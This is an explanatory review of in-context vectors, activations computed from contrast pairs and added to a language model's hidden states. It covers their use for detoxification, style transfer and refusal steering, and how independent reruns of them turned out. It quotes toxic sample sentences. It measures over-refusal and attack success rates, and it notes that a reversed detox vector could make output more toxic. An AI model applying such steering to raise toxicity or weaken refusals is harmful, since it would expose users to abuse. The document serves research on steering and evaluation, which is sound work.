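# In-context vectors for detoxification, style transfer and safety steering

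## What is an in-context vector, and what problem was it meant to solve?

An in-context vector is a list of numbers that researchers compute from a few pairs of example texts and add to a language model's internal state while the model writes. This pushes the output from one side of the pairs towards the other, such as from rude to polite, so the prompt no longer has to include the examples. Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou presented the technique in a 2024 paper. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the vectors from the original description and tested them against a rival method.

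For the task of making rude text polite, the pairs look like this. Moskovskiy, Dementieva and Panchenko (2022), in *Exploring Cross-lingual Textual Style Transfer with Large Multilingual Language Models*, print these five from ParaDetox, a public collection of toxic sentences with polite paraphrases:

| Toxic sentence | Polite rewrite |
|---|---|
| delete the page and shut up | Please delete the page. |
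| sh\*t is crazy around here | It is crazy around here. |
| you gotta admit that was f\*ckin hilarious though! | you gotta admit that was hilarious though! |
| f\*ck you taking credit for some sh\*t i wanted to do | You are taking credit for something I wanted to do |
| my computer is broken and my phone too!! wtf is this devil sh\*t??? | Both my computer and phone are broken. |

The usual way to use such pairs is to put them in the prompt. *GPT-DETOX* (Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj, 2024) did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The prompt starts with an instruction to replace offensive words with respectful ones. It then lists the pairs, with each toxic sentence marked as an input and its rewrite as an output, and ends with a new toxic sentence whose output is left blank for the model to fill in. Each pair is called a demonstration. In-context learning is when a model picks up a task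 from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training fixed).

On the 671 test sentences of ParaDetox, a classifier rated 97% of the model's rewrites as non-toxic when the prompt contained only an instruction, and 92% when it also contained five random demonstrations. With the demonstrations, the model kept more of the original wording, and the similarity in meaning between rewrite and original rose from 0.74 to 0.85, where 1 is the maximum.

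A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which a series of layers revises in turn. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from the last token's hidden state at the final layer. Demonstrations can affect the next token only through these hidden states, because nothing else in the model changes.

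Liu and colleagues change the model's hidden states directly. In Brumley and colleagues' restatement, the method starts with five contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ mainly in the property to change. It runs the toxic and the polite sentence of each pair through the model and takes the main direction of the difference between their hidden states as the vector. It then multiplies the vector by a chosen number, the steering strength, and adds the result to the hidden states at every layer and every token of the new text. The prompt contains only the sentence to be rewritten and, in the original tests, the cue "Paraphrase:".

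*Beyond Demonstrations* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "in-context vector" more broadly, for any activations extracted from demonstrations and injected again later, whichever part of the model they come from. "Example-derived vector" is a less confusing name for that family, and leaves "in-context vector" for the method of Liu and colleagues.

### Why replace the demonstrations?

The most obvious motive is to save computation. Cai and colleagues object that the model has to process the demonstrations again on every call. How much this matters depends partly on their length. The five pairs above total fewer than eighty words, but demonstrations of how an assistant should answer are longer. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used a system prompt and three fixed examples to get models without any assistant training to give helpful and safe answers.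 Their example answers contain background, enumerated steps and a closing summary with safety remarks. However, Lin and colleagues also note that software can process a fixed opening once and store the result. Only examples retrieved afresh for each query need processing every time. The saving is therefore largest for prompts whose examples vary with the query, but a single vector computed in advance is not an equivalent replacement for those examples. A vector still frees the space that demonstrations occupy when it replaces a fixed prompt.

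Prompting also offers no direct control over how strongly the examples affect the output. If the rewrites change too little, a user can reword the instruction or add examples, and Pesaranghader and colleagues tried one, three, five, eight and ten demonstrations, but the number of examples doesn't measure the strength of their effect. Steering strength is a single number that a user can change between calls to the model, though too high a value ruins the text. Not every vector derived from examples can be adjusted this way. When Brumley and colleagues tried to vary the strength of function vectors, which are built from a few attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another), the output became incoherent.

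The remaining motive is that in-context learning is unstable, because its results depend on which demonstrations the prompt contains and on their order. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that order alone can shift accuracy by tens of percentage points. Newer measurements show smaller effects. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew ten sets of examples, shuffled each into ten orders, and ran the resulting prompts on fifteen models, most of them small open ones. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points when the set changed and about 2.0 when the order changed. These figures are not directly comparable with the older ones, which describe the gap between good and bad orders. If the scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of two points implies a gap of roughly six points between the best and worst of ten orders,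 which is still a nuisance but well below the tens of points reported earlier.

Li and colleagues tested classification and mathematics, so their results may not carry over to politeness. For toxic sentences, the choice of examples seems to matter little. When Pesaranghader and colleagues replaced random demonstrations with ones similar in meaning to the input, their overall score rose only from 0.75 to 0.77. It is also unclear why a vector would be less sensitive to the choice of examples, since it comes from the same handful of them. Brumley and colleagues found that the vector's effect depended heavily on which examples they used.

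### What "safety" covers

Researchers working on these vectors have three aims, and they often call all of them safety. The first is to remove toxic wording (insults, slurs and abuse). The second is to change a text's style, such as from informal to formal or from gloomy to cheerful, without changing its content. The third is to make a model refuse harmful requests.

*MultiParaDetox* (Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko, 2024) classes the rewriting of toxic sentences as a form of textual style transfer. Refusal is a separate problem, because a model could give harmful instructions politely or use foul language to refuse. Polite instructions for breaking into a house contain no toxic words, so a vector that makes the wording kinder might leave the instructions intact.

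This confusion is common. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study a popular toxicity classifier, and describes a recurring pattern in which authors ask a question about the safety of language models and answer it with a toxicity score, without mentioning the mismatch. In a small example from the literature on vectors, Cai and colleagues cite the work of Liu and colleagues for "reducing harmful outputs", although the detoxification task that Brumley and colleagues describe consists of rewording toxic sentences.

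### Toxic rewriting and toxic continuation

"Detoxification" can refer to two tasks. In one, toxic rewriting, the model receives a toxic sentence and has to say the same thing politely. Moskovskiy and colleagues hold that one metric is not enough for this task, because an ideal output changes the style, preserves the content and is grammatical. They score each sentence on all three, multiply the scores and average the products across sentences.

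In toxic continuation, the model receives the beginning of a text and must continue it without becoming abusive. The standard test comes from Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They cut 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and had models complete each first half, the prompt, 25 times, using up to 20 tokens per completion. They measured the highest toxicity score among each prompt's 25 completions, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced at least one toxic completion for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the harmless ones.

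Models fail at the two tasks in different ways. In rewriting, the model has to remove offensive material from an existing text, and it may copy too much or lose the meaning. In continuation, the model has no meaning to preserve, so a bland change of subject counts as a success. But any abuse comes from the model itself, and one bad completion in 25 is enough to fail.

Filtering out toxic words can score well when the task is rewriting toxic text, yet do almost nothing to prevent toxic continuations. One of the baselines of Moskovskiy and colleagues is a script that only deletes words on a list of toxic terms. In English it scored 0.81 out of 1 for non-toxic style, but it broke the grammar. Gehman and colleagues tried the nearest equivalent for continuation, barring GPT-2 from producing any word on a list of profanities and slurs. The share of harmless openings with at least one toxic completion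 fell from 48% to 43%. The two studies used different classifiers and scoring, so the effect sizes are not exactly comparable. A vector computed from pairs like the five above might also act on vocabulary and have the same limitation.

### The measures and what they miss

Nearly all toxicity figures come from a classifier, a separate model that gives a text a score between 0 and 1. Researchers then choose a threshold above which the text counts as toxic. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5, Moskovskiy and colleagues 0.8, and Brumley and colleagues 0.9, each with a different classifier. The most widely used classifier is Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Gehman and colleagues treat its score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this because Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that was half toxic, unlike any real collection of text. When Gehman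 and colleagues rated 100 human-written documents themselves, their ratings correlated with the classifier's scores at 0.83. For 100 texts by GPT-2, which are more relevant here because they are machine-written, the correlation was 0.65.

Hartmann and colleagues list Perspective's known errors. The tool processes each text without its context, so it gives higher toxicity scores to people who quote abuse in order to answer it. It misses implicit hatred, over-flags African-American English, and in early versions rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

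Toxicity scores also change over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that testing the same models on different dates led to different conclusions, because Jigsaw had updated the classifier in between. Rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version cut the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49%. Toxicity figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and nobody will be able to recompute the old ones after 31 December 2026, when the service ends according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

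A string of blank lines passes any toxicity classifier, so papers report measures of text quality alongside. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big),$$

where *p* is the probability that the scoring model gives to each token after the ones before it. Low values usually go with fluent text. They also go with endless repetition, which is very predictable, and the value depends on which model does the scoring.

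Two further measures target repetition. Distinct n-grams, or Dist-1 and Dist-2, give the share of single words and of two-word sequences in a text that are different from one another. "Good food good food" has two different words out of four, so its Dist-1 is 0.5. Generation entropy uses the frequencies of two-word and three-word sequences. If *f*(*g*) is the share of all sequences of a given length that are the sequence *g*, the entropy for that length is

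$$H = -\sum_{g} f(g)\log f(g),$$

and generation entropy is a weighted average of the values for the two lengths. It drops as a text begins to loop. Brumley and colleagues, whose steered models sometimes produced little but line breaks, excluded outputs with an entropy of 2.0 or less from grading in some of their tests. They call the measure fluency, which is generous: words in random order would score very well on it, and on Dist-1 and Dist-2 too.

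Refusal needs its own pair of measures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, as does one that steering has reduced to gibberish. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biological research questions, Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the panel but had a near-zero Youden's J. In its general form, this statistic is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused.

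False refusal rates depend heavily on the questions used. Testers favour harmless requests that sound dangerous. *aiXamine* (2025) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The test sets are often small. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) reports a rise from 14.8% to 16.4% on 250 such prompts, a difference of four answers.

The method of counting refusals also matters. *aiXamine* has another language model judge each reply. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of a reply with a list of stock refusal phrases and ignores the rest. This method counts an apology followed by a full answer as a refusal, and it can miss a refusal in unusual words. It can be misleading when used to test vectors, because a vector that changes tone can change how a reply opens without changing whether the reply helps.

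## How is the vector built and added to the model?

Liu and colleagues' method requires no training. Besides Brumley and colleagues, two later papers describe it second-hand. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, used it to steer models towards safe answers to harmful questions, and they give the most detail. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tried a version of it on small models that they had trained from scratch. In these accounts the method has six steps:

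1. Run the two halves of each contrast pair through the model separately. "delete the page and shut up" is one run and "Please delete the page." is another.
2. At every layer, record the hidden state of the last token, which is the only token that the model processes with the whole sentence in view. Join the states from all layers into one long list. Llama 2 7B, the Meta model that Brumley and colleagues mainly used, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, so the list has 131,072 numbers.
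3. Subtract the toxic sentence's list from the polite sentence's list. Five pairs give five differences.
4. Reduce the differences to a single direction.
5. Cut that direction into one piece per layer and multiply each piece by the steering strength.
6. When the model processes new text, add each layer's piece to the hidden state of every token at that layer.

If $h_{l,t}$ is the hidden state of token *t* at layer *l*, $v_l$ the piece for that layer and $\alpha$ the strength, the last two steps amount to

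$$h_{l,t} \leftarrow h_{l,t} + \alpha\, v_l .$$

### What the subtraction leaves

A hidden state carries information about a sentence's topic and grammar as well as its tone. Subtracting one state from another cancels what the two sentences share. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) uses the same subtraction to study how models process text, for example by comparing "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was". It warns that subtracting a single pair captures every way the two texts differ, including ways the researcher did not intend. Using several pairs helps because accidental differences vary between pairs and partly cancel out.

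Differences that recur across pairs don't cancel. In the five ParaDetox pairs above, every toxic sentence starts with a lower-case letter, while four of the five rewrites start with a capital. Three rewrites end in a full stop, and none of the toxic sentences does. A vector built from these pairs would probably encode tidy typing as well as politeness. Reading only the last token makes this worse, since in three of the pairs the method would compare a full stop with a word or a row of question marks. *Contrastive Projection* recommends pairs whose tokens match at the point where the researcher reads the states. The risk is realistic, since Brumley and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues deliberately used their vectors to control the capitalisation of first letters.

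Averaging hidden states over more tokens reduces the influence of the final punctuation mark. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026), which builds vectors for individual users' writing styles, averages the hidden states at one layer over all tokens of an answer. The model itself generates the negative answer in each pair, so nobody has to write one.

Some tasks have no natural negative example, so for tasks such as capitalising a word, Brumley and colleagues paired the right answer with a random string of one to five words. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, wanted a vector for good reasoning. They first asked the model for wrong answers, but dropped this idea because giving a wrong answer on request might itself take good reasoning. One of their replacements was a string of 75 random characters.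 A vector built from that contrast includes everything that separates sensible text from noise, which is much more than reasoning. Toxic sentences and their rewrites are a better contrast, since both are ordinary sentences about the same thing.

### Mean or principal direction

The simplest way to reduce several differences to one vector is to take their mean. Liu and colleagues use the principal direction instead. Hazra and colleagues define it as the direction that maximises

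$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(v^{\top} d_i\right)^2,$$

where $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are the differences and *v* has length 1. The term $v^{\top} d_i$ measures how far the difference $d_i$ extends along *v*, so the best *v* is the one along which the differences extend furthest, on a squared average.

Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers and that two contrast pairs gave the differences (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their mean is (2, 2). The principal direction is the one along which the differences have the largest average squared length. Along (1, 1), each difference extends about 2.83, so the average square is 8. Along (1, −1), they extend about 1.41 and −1.41, so the average square is 2. No direction gives more than 8, so the principal direction is (1, 1), the same as that of the mean.

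Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard technique for finding such directions, normally begins by centring the data, which means subtracting the mean. Here, centring turns the differences into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the principal direction becomes (1, −1), at right angles to the mean. This direction captures how the pairs differ from one another, so a vector along it would push the text towards the peculiarities of one pair and away from those of the other, with no push towards politeness. Without centring, PCA finds what the pairs have in common.

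The formula of Hazra and colleagues does not centre the data, but many ready-made PCA routines do so automatically, so two implementations of the same method could produce very different vectors. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, point out that in the extreme case where all pairs differ by exactly the same vector, the mean recovers that vector perfectly, while PCA with centring cannot identify any direction because no variation remains.

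*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers a variant that avoids this problem by subtracting the midpoint of each pair from both of its halves. In the example, this gives (1.5, 0.5), (−1.5, −0.5), (0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −1.5). These points are symmetric around zero, so centring changes nothing and PCA finds (1, 1). *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) instead multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random before applying PCA. With many pairs, the signs roughly balance and the mean shrinks towards zero, but with few pairs they may not. In the example, PCA with centring finds (1, 1) if the two signs differ and (1, −1) if they are the same.

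PCA also doesn't determine the vector's sign. The vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) score equally well, although one makes text more polite and the other more toxic. *EasySteer* measures how far the positive and negative examples extend along the direction, and reverses it if the negative ones extend further. The mean needs no such check. Højer and colleagues improved a model's results on school mathematics with a PCA vector, but only at a negative strength. Their formula includes no sign check, so the vector may have pointed the wrong way.

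Im and Li also prove a general result in favour of the mean. They measure the error of a vector *v* by how far the shifted negative examples land from their positive partners:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_{+} - h_{-} - v\rVert^2 .$$

The mean of the differences always minimises this error. In the example, adding nothing leaves an average error of 10, and adding (2, 2) reduces it to 2. A step of length 1 along (1, −1) increases it to 11.

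This is a standard property of averages, and a small distance between hidden states doesn't guarantee good text, so the experiments matter more than the proof. Im and Li steered Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusal and willingness to accept correction. They added every vector at the same layer and chose the best strength for each method on separate data. The mean gave higher accuracy than PCA of the differences on all seven behaviours, by 6 to 48 percentage points. When they plotted the hidden states for willingness to accept correction, the positive and negative examples differed along a direction nearly at right angles to the PCA vector, much as in the two-dimensional example.

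Im and Li describe PCA as finding the direction of greatest variance, which implies centring. Their results are therefore strong evidence against PCA with centring, but weaker evidence against the formula that Hazra and colleagues attribute to Liu and colleagues. Without centring, PCA and the mean should give similar directions when the pairs mostly agree, but they diverge when one pair is unusual. PCA squares the length of each difference, so a difference ten times as long as the others counts a hundred times as much in PCA but only ten times as much in the mean. With only five pairs, one odd pair could dominate the PCA vector, so the mean looks like the safer default.

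### Adding the vector

Suppose a token's hidden state is (4, 0), the vector is the mean from the example, (2, 2), and the steering strength is 0.5. Adding half the vector to the state gives (5, 1). This turns the state slightly towards the vector's direction and increases its length from 4 to about 5.10.

Hazra and colleagues then shrink or stretch the new state to its old length:

$$h' = (h + \alpha v)\cdot\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h + \alpha v\rVert}.$$

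In the example, rescaling changes (5, 1) to about (3.92, 0.78). This keeps the turn of about 11 degrees but removes the extra length. The first number ends up lower than it started, even though the vector added to it. Hazra and colleagues rescale to preserve the model's existing abilities. Rescaling stops the states from growing as each layer adds its vector, but it doesn't limit how far they turn. With a strength of 10, the addition gives (24, 20), which rescaling reduces to about (3.07, 2.56). The length is right, but the state now points in almost the same direction as the vector. Little of the original state is left, so a strong vector can still ruin the text.

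The effect of a given strength depends on the length of the vector. A mean keeps the size of the original differences, while a principal direction always has length 1. In the example, a strength of 0.5 with the principal direction would give only (4.35, 0.35). Højer and colleagues lengthen their PCA vectors to match the size of the model's hidden states before applying a strength. The strengths reported in different papers are therefore not comparable. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, give 0.1 as the default for in-context vectors on language tasks, while Im and Li try values from 0.5 to 3 for vectors at a single layer.

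The size of the shift at each layer also depends on the number of layers, because Liu and colleagues compute one direction for all layers together and each layer receives only a piece of it. If all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B had equal shares, each piece would have a length of about 0.18. In practice the shares are unequal, because layers with larger differences weigh more in the PCA. The small shifts add up, since each layer works on states that earlier layers have already shifted.

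Højer and colleagues add their vector only at the middle layer, and Im and Li add theirs only at layer 13. For in-context vectors, Brumley and colleagues found that using fewer layers weakened the effect. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that computing one direction across all layers gave nearly random results in their models, whereas a version for a single layer worked. Their result is weak evidence about politeness in a large language model, because their models had as few as three layers and had learned only simple functions of numbers, and because Yang and colleagues had to change the method to suit prompts in which inputs and outputs alternate.

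### Task vectors and function vectors

In-context vectors come from separate sentences, while another family of example-derived vectors comes from a complete prompt with demonstrations, at the point where the model is about to answer. Saglam and colleagues give the example of a prompt for finding opposites, "vanish → appear, short → tall, increase →", which the model should continue with "decrease".

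Hendel et al. introduced the task vector in 2023. According to Yang et al. and Saglam et al., the researcher ends the prompt with a dummy query, such as "increase →", and stores the final arrow's hidden state at one layer. The next prompt contains only a new query, such as "hot →", and the stored state replaces the arrow's state at the chosen layer. Later layers can still use the "hot" token, so they have both the task and the word to apply it to. Researchers try every layer and keep the one that gives the best answers, usually near the middle of the model. PICA, a method for aligning chat models, also replaces hidden states instead of adding to them.

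This procedure depends on a separator such as the arrow. *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* (2024) also uses the separator, but stores the attention heads' outputs at that position and takes them from several early layers instead of one.

Function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced, also use attention heads, but only those that affect the task most. Brumley and colleagues describe the construction for Llama 2 7B:

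1. Run 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each and record the average output of every attention head.
2. Take 25 more prompts and shuffle their answers, so that "vanish" might go with "tall". These prompts have the right format but no longer demonstrate the task.
3. For each head, measure how much its average output from the intact prompts helps the model recover the correct answer. Researchers call this the head's causal indirect effect.
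4. Select the 20 heads with the largest effect and add up their average outputs.
5. Add the sum at one layer, about a third of the way through the model.

If *A* is the set of selected heads and $\bar a_{l,j}$ the average output of head *j* in layer *l*, the function vector is

$$v_{\mathrm{FV}} = \sum_{(l,j)\in A} \bar a_{l,j}.$$

Saglam and colleagues object that this sum gives all selected heads the same weight and ignores the rest. They instead learn a weight for every head by gradient descent and build a separate vector for each layer. Learning the weights loses much of the original idea's simplicity, since they collected 10,000 samples per task and trained for about 120,000 steps on language tasks. The detoxification method DESTEIN also weights heads individually.

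### Why the two families might capture different things

A contrast pair contains two finished texts and no instruction to turn one into the other, so the difference between them should represent a property of text, such as politeness. For a function vector, the researcher shows the model inputs with their outputs and records its state just before it answers. That state should represent an operation, such as finding an opposite. Polite rewriting requires both, because the model has to rephrase the sentence and make it polite. An in-context vector may supply the politeness but not the instruction to rewrite, which could be why Liu and colleagues kept the cue "Paraphrase:" in the prompt.

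Brumley and colleagues suggest instead that a few attention heads handle precise tasks, while broad changes of behaviour involve much more of the model. In their tests, the 20 selected heads had a large combined effect on naming a country's capital and a small one on detoxification, and function vectors worked well on the first task and poorly on the second. This evidence is a correlation across seven tasks. Moving the function vector from its usual early layer to two middle layers improved its results on detoxification and sentiment by up to 21%. So function vectors contain some information about style, and part of their apparent weakness came from adding them at the wrong layer.

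Results from Saglam and colleagues also complicate the division between properties and operations. In their tests on GPT-J, an older open model, in-context vectors scored higher than function vectors on 14 of 15 precise language tasks when the prompt contained no demonstrations, though often by less than the margin of error. They attribute this to the in-context method's use of a separate vector for each layer. The number of layers that receive a vector may matter as much as what the vector encodes, so a fair comparison would have to use the same number of layers for both methods.

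### Vector arithmetic

Because steering is addition, researchers can combine or reverse vectors with ordinary arithmetic. To make a text both polite and cheerful, they could add

$$\alpha_1 v_{\text{polite}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{cheerful}},$$

with a separate strength for each property. A negative strength reverses a vector. Im and Li tested this on their seven behaviours, and the mean again worked better than the other vectors. A detoxification vector with a negative strength should likewise make text more toxic, so anyone who can add the vector can also misuse it.

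Combining vectors works best if they are at right angles. Suppose the politeness vector is (2, 2) and the cheerfulness vector is (−2, 1). Their sum is (0, 3), which has only three quarters of the original push towards politeness because the cheerfulness vector points partly the other way. A cheerfulness vector of (1, −1) would leave that push unchanged. Rescaling weakens both effects because both properties must then fit within a state of fixed length. Even vectors at right angles may interfere in later layers, because those layers do more than add vectors.

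Hazra and colleagues combine an in-context vector with a "harm vector", which they use to edit the model's weights. To compute the harm vector, they train a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtract the original weights from the copy's. The term "task vector" originally referred to such differences in weights. They keep only the largest entries of the difference and subtract a multiple of them from the weights of the model they want to make safer. They then add an in-context vector built from about 30 harmful questions, each with a harmful and a safe answer.

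On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate of Llama 2 7B Chat was 19.8%. Changing the weights alone reduced it to 12.9%, adding the in-context vector alone to 14.6%, and doing both to 6.2%. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the rate fell from 61.0% to 39.8%, 44.2% and 24.2%, respectively. For both models, the combined reduction is close to the sum of the separate reductions. This is encouraging for combining interventions by arithmetic, but these two act on different parts of the model and both aim at safety. Adding two in-context vectors for different properties to the same hidden states is a harder case.

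### What access the method requires

To build and use an in-context vector, a researcher must be able to read the model's hidden states and change them while it runs. Anyone running a model with public weights can do this, as can companies that run their own models, but users of a commercial interface that only accepts and returns text cannot. Pesaranghader and colleagues, for example, could not have added a vector to GPT-3.5 Turbo unless OpenAI had offered that as a feature.

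Building an in-context vector takes little computation. Five contrast pairs require ten short runs, and the resulting vector for Llama 2 7B takes up about a quarter of a megabyte at two bytes per number. Finding a good strength takes longer, because the researcher has to generate and grade text at each setting. Function vectors take more computation to build. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each one separately on 25 prompts takes 25,600 runs. Brumley and colleagues gave up on varying the number of these prompts because it took too much computation. The harm vector of Hazra and colleagues requires training a copy of the model.

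A vector is specific to the model that produced it. Another model may have a different number of layers or longer hidden states, and even if the sizes match, the same direction may mean something different. A developer who switches models therefore has to run the contrast pairs through the new one and find a new strength.

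## Do the reported results hold up in independent tests?

The reported results hold up in part. According to Brumley and colleagues, Liu and colleagues claimed that an in-context vector captures a task compactly and can replace demonstrations in the prompt. Their tests included detoxification, sentiment and text formatting. The vectors that Brumley and colleagues rebuilt did make outputs less toxic and more positive. But the largest gains they report came with badly damaged text, and the effect varied greatly with the examples and their layout.

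Independent replications are rare in this field. According to *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, researchers mostly test a steering method on datasets made for that method, where it does well, and often skip the datasets used in earlier work.

### The rerun

Brumley and colleagues compared in-context vectors with function vectors, which come from a few attention heads, mainly on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Their paper mentions seven tasks but describes six. Four are precise: giving a word's opposite, giving a synonym, capitalising a word, and naming a country's capital city. In these, an answer counts as correct if its first word matches that of the expected answer. The other two, which they call behavioural tasks, are detoxification and turning negative reviews positive.

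For detoxification, they started from the ParaDetox sentences that OpenAI's GPT-4 rated most toxic. They replaced the human rewrites with new ones by GPT-4, which gave 1,057 pairs. They allowed GPT-4 to change a sentence's message if it could not otherwise make the sentence respectful, so the two sentences in a pair differ more in content than those in the original pairs. For sentiment, they had GPT-4 shorten 1,000 one-star Yelp reviews to at most 25 words each and then write positive versions.

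To measure toxicity, Brumley and colleagues used the safety classifier from ParlAI, a dialogue research toolkit, as Liu and colleagues had. Their threshold of 0.9 was lenient, since an output rated unsafe with a probability of 0.85 still passed. They used a second classifier, SiEBERT, to determine whether reviews were positive.

They also dropped the cue "Paraphrase:" from the prompt to see what the vector does by itself. The model received only the toxic sentence, labelled as a question, and an empty slot for the answer. Nothing in this prompt asks for a rewrite, and neither classifier checks whether the output keeps the meaning of the input, so a polite reply or a change of subject passes. The test therefore resembles toxic continuation more than toxic rewriting, and it can't show whether Liu and colleagues' vectors rewrite well when the cue is present.

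Brumley and colleagues tried many steering strengths and numbers of demonstrations for each task and reported the best in-context vector. They did not tune the function vectors this way, which gives in-context vectors an advantage in the comparison.

Even so, function vectors outperformed in-context vectors on all four precise tasks. They also did better when the prompt contained three demonstrations with shuffled answers, and when the question was part of an ordinary sentence. In-context vectors improved on the unsteered model in the simplest setting, but in ordinary sentences they made little or no difference on some of the tasks. But in-context vectors did better on both behavioural tasks, and function vectors made the reviews more negative than they were without steering.

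The result on precise tasks conflicts with Saglam and colleagues' test on GPT-J, where in-context vectors usually performed slightly better. The two groups used different models and examples, so the ranking remains unsettled.

Precise tasks may also be an unfair test of the method. According to *Implicit In-context Learning* (2024), Liu and colleagues designed it mainly for open-ended text. That paper uses in-context vectors as a baseline for a rival technique and has to improvise the contrast pairs, using each demonstration's question as the negative text and its answer as the positive text. A question and its answer differ in much more than the task, so results with these vectors are weak evidence of what the method can do. The paper also lists a separate best strength for each task. Brumley and colleagues also had trouble setting the strength, because the highest strength that left the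 text readable varied widely between tasks and lower strengths often had no noticeable effect.

### High scores on broken text

The most striking numbers are in the appendix of Brumley and colleagues' paper. They come from vectors built with a question-and-answer format, which the paper doesn't use for its main results on behavioural tasks.

| Task and measure | Unsteered | Function vector | In-context vector |
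|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxification: outputs not marked unsafe | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Dist-1 | 83.2 | 82.1 | 47.4 |
| Dist-2 | 84.5 | 79.4 | 50.6 |
| Generation entropy | 3.49 | 3.06 | 2.74 |
| Sentiment: outputs rated positive | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
| Dist-1 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 75.8 |
| Dist-2 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 71.8 |
| Generation entropy | 3.52 | 3.45 | 2.37 |

The detoxification column is labeled Llama 2 7B, the version without chat training, but the caption refers to Pythia 6.9B, another open model, so it's unclear which model produced these figures. The sentiment figures are from the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Dist-1 and Dist-2 are percentages here.

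The in-context vector raised the share of acceptable outputs by 29 points on detoxification and by 63 on sentiment, but the share of distinct words in the detoxification outputs fell from 83% to 47%. In a few examples that Brumley and colleagues print, steered Pythia responded to one vulgar sentence with only line breaks and the label for an answer, and to an insult aimed at political opponents by repeating the words "However, the law". Steered Llama did better with a complaint about a car rental firm, answering with praise for the firm's great deals and friendly staff.

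To keep such text from counting as a success, Brumley and colleagues graded only outputs with an entropy above 2.0. They also left out any in-context vector if fewer than 60% of its outputs passed this filter. Of the examples above, only the car rental reply would have passed.

The filter is sensible, but it means that the 96.2% is a share of only the outputs that were readable enough to grade. If a vector only just met the 60% requirement, about 58% of all its outputs (0.60 × 96.2%) would be both gradable and non-toxic. That is less than the unsteered model's 67.2%, assuming that nearly all of the unsteered outputs passed the filter. This is a worst case, since the true share of gradable outputs may be much higher than 60%, but the published figures don't exclude it. The sentiment result holds up better, because the same worst case gives 52% positive outputs, still more than double the unsteered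 23.8%.

A threshold of 2.0 also lets through quite repetitive text. The average entropy for sentiment, 2.37, is much closer to the threshold than to the 3.52 measured without steering.

The way these vectors were built is another reason to doubt that they had much to do with politeness. In the layout used for the table, both halves of a contrast pair have the toxic sentence as the question. The positive half continues with the polite rewrite and the negative half with a few random words. Subtraction largely cancels the toxic sentence and leaves the difference between a polite sentence and random words, so the vector has the same weakness as the one that Højer and colleagues built with random characters. Some of the fall in toxicity may come from the damage to the text.

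When Brumley and colleagues returned to Liu and colleagues' plain layout, which pairs each toxic sentence with its rewrite, the text became much more fluent and the steering somewhat weaker. These plainer vectors beat function vectors in the main results, and at the best steering strengths they usually had only minor effects on fluency. The finding that in-context vectors can change tone therefore holds for mostly fluent text, but the impression that they can remove nearly all toxicity comes from the broken text.

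### The same method with different examples

On capitalisation, the question-and-answer layout had the opposite effect. Brumley and colleagues first followed the original method closely, using five plain contrast pairs. The steered model capitalised 25.9% of words correctly, slightly fewer than the unsteered model's 28.8%. This was surprising because Liu and colleagues had succeeded with capital letters. With the question-and-answer layout, accuracy rose to 66.5% and fluency hardly changed. The function vector reached 97.1% accuracy.

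Layout therefore changed the score by 40 points on capitalisation, a task that a few lines of code can do perfectly. The layout that raised the capitalisation score ruined the text in detoxification. Brumley and colleagues conclude that in-context vectors overfit to the style of their demonstrations, so they work in prompts that closely resemble the examples but lose their effect or damage the text in other prompts.

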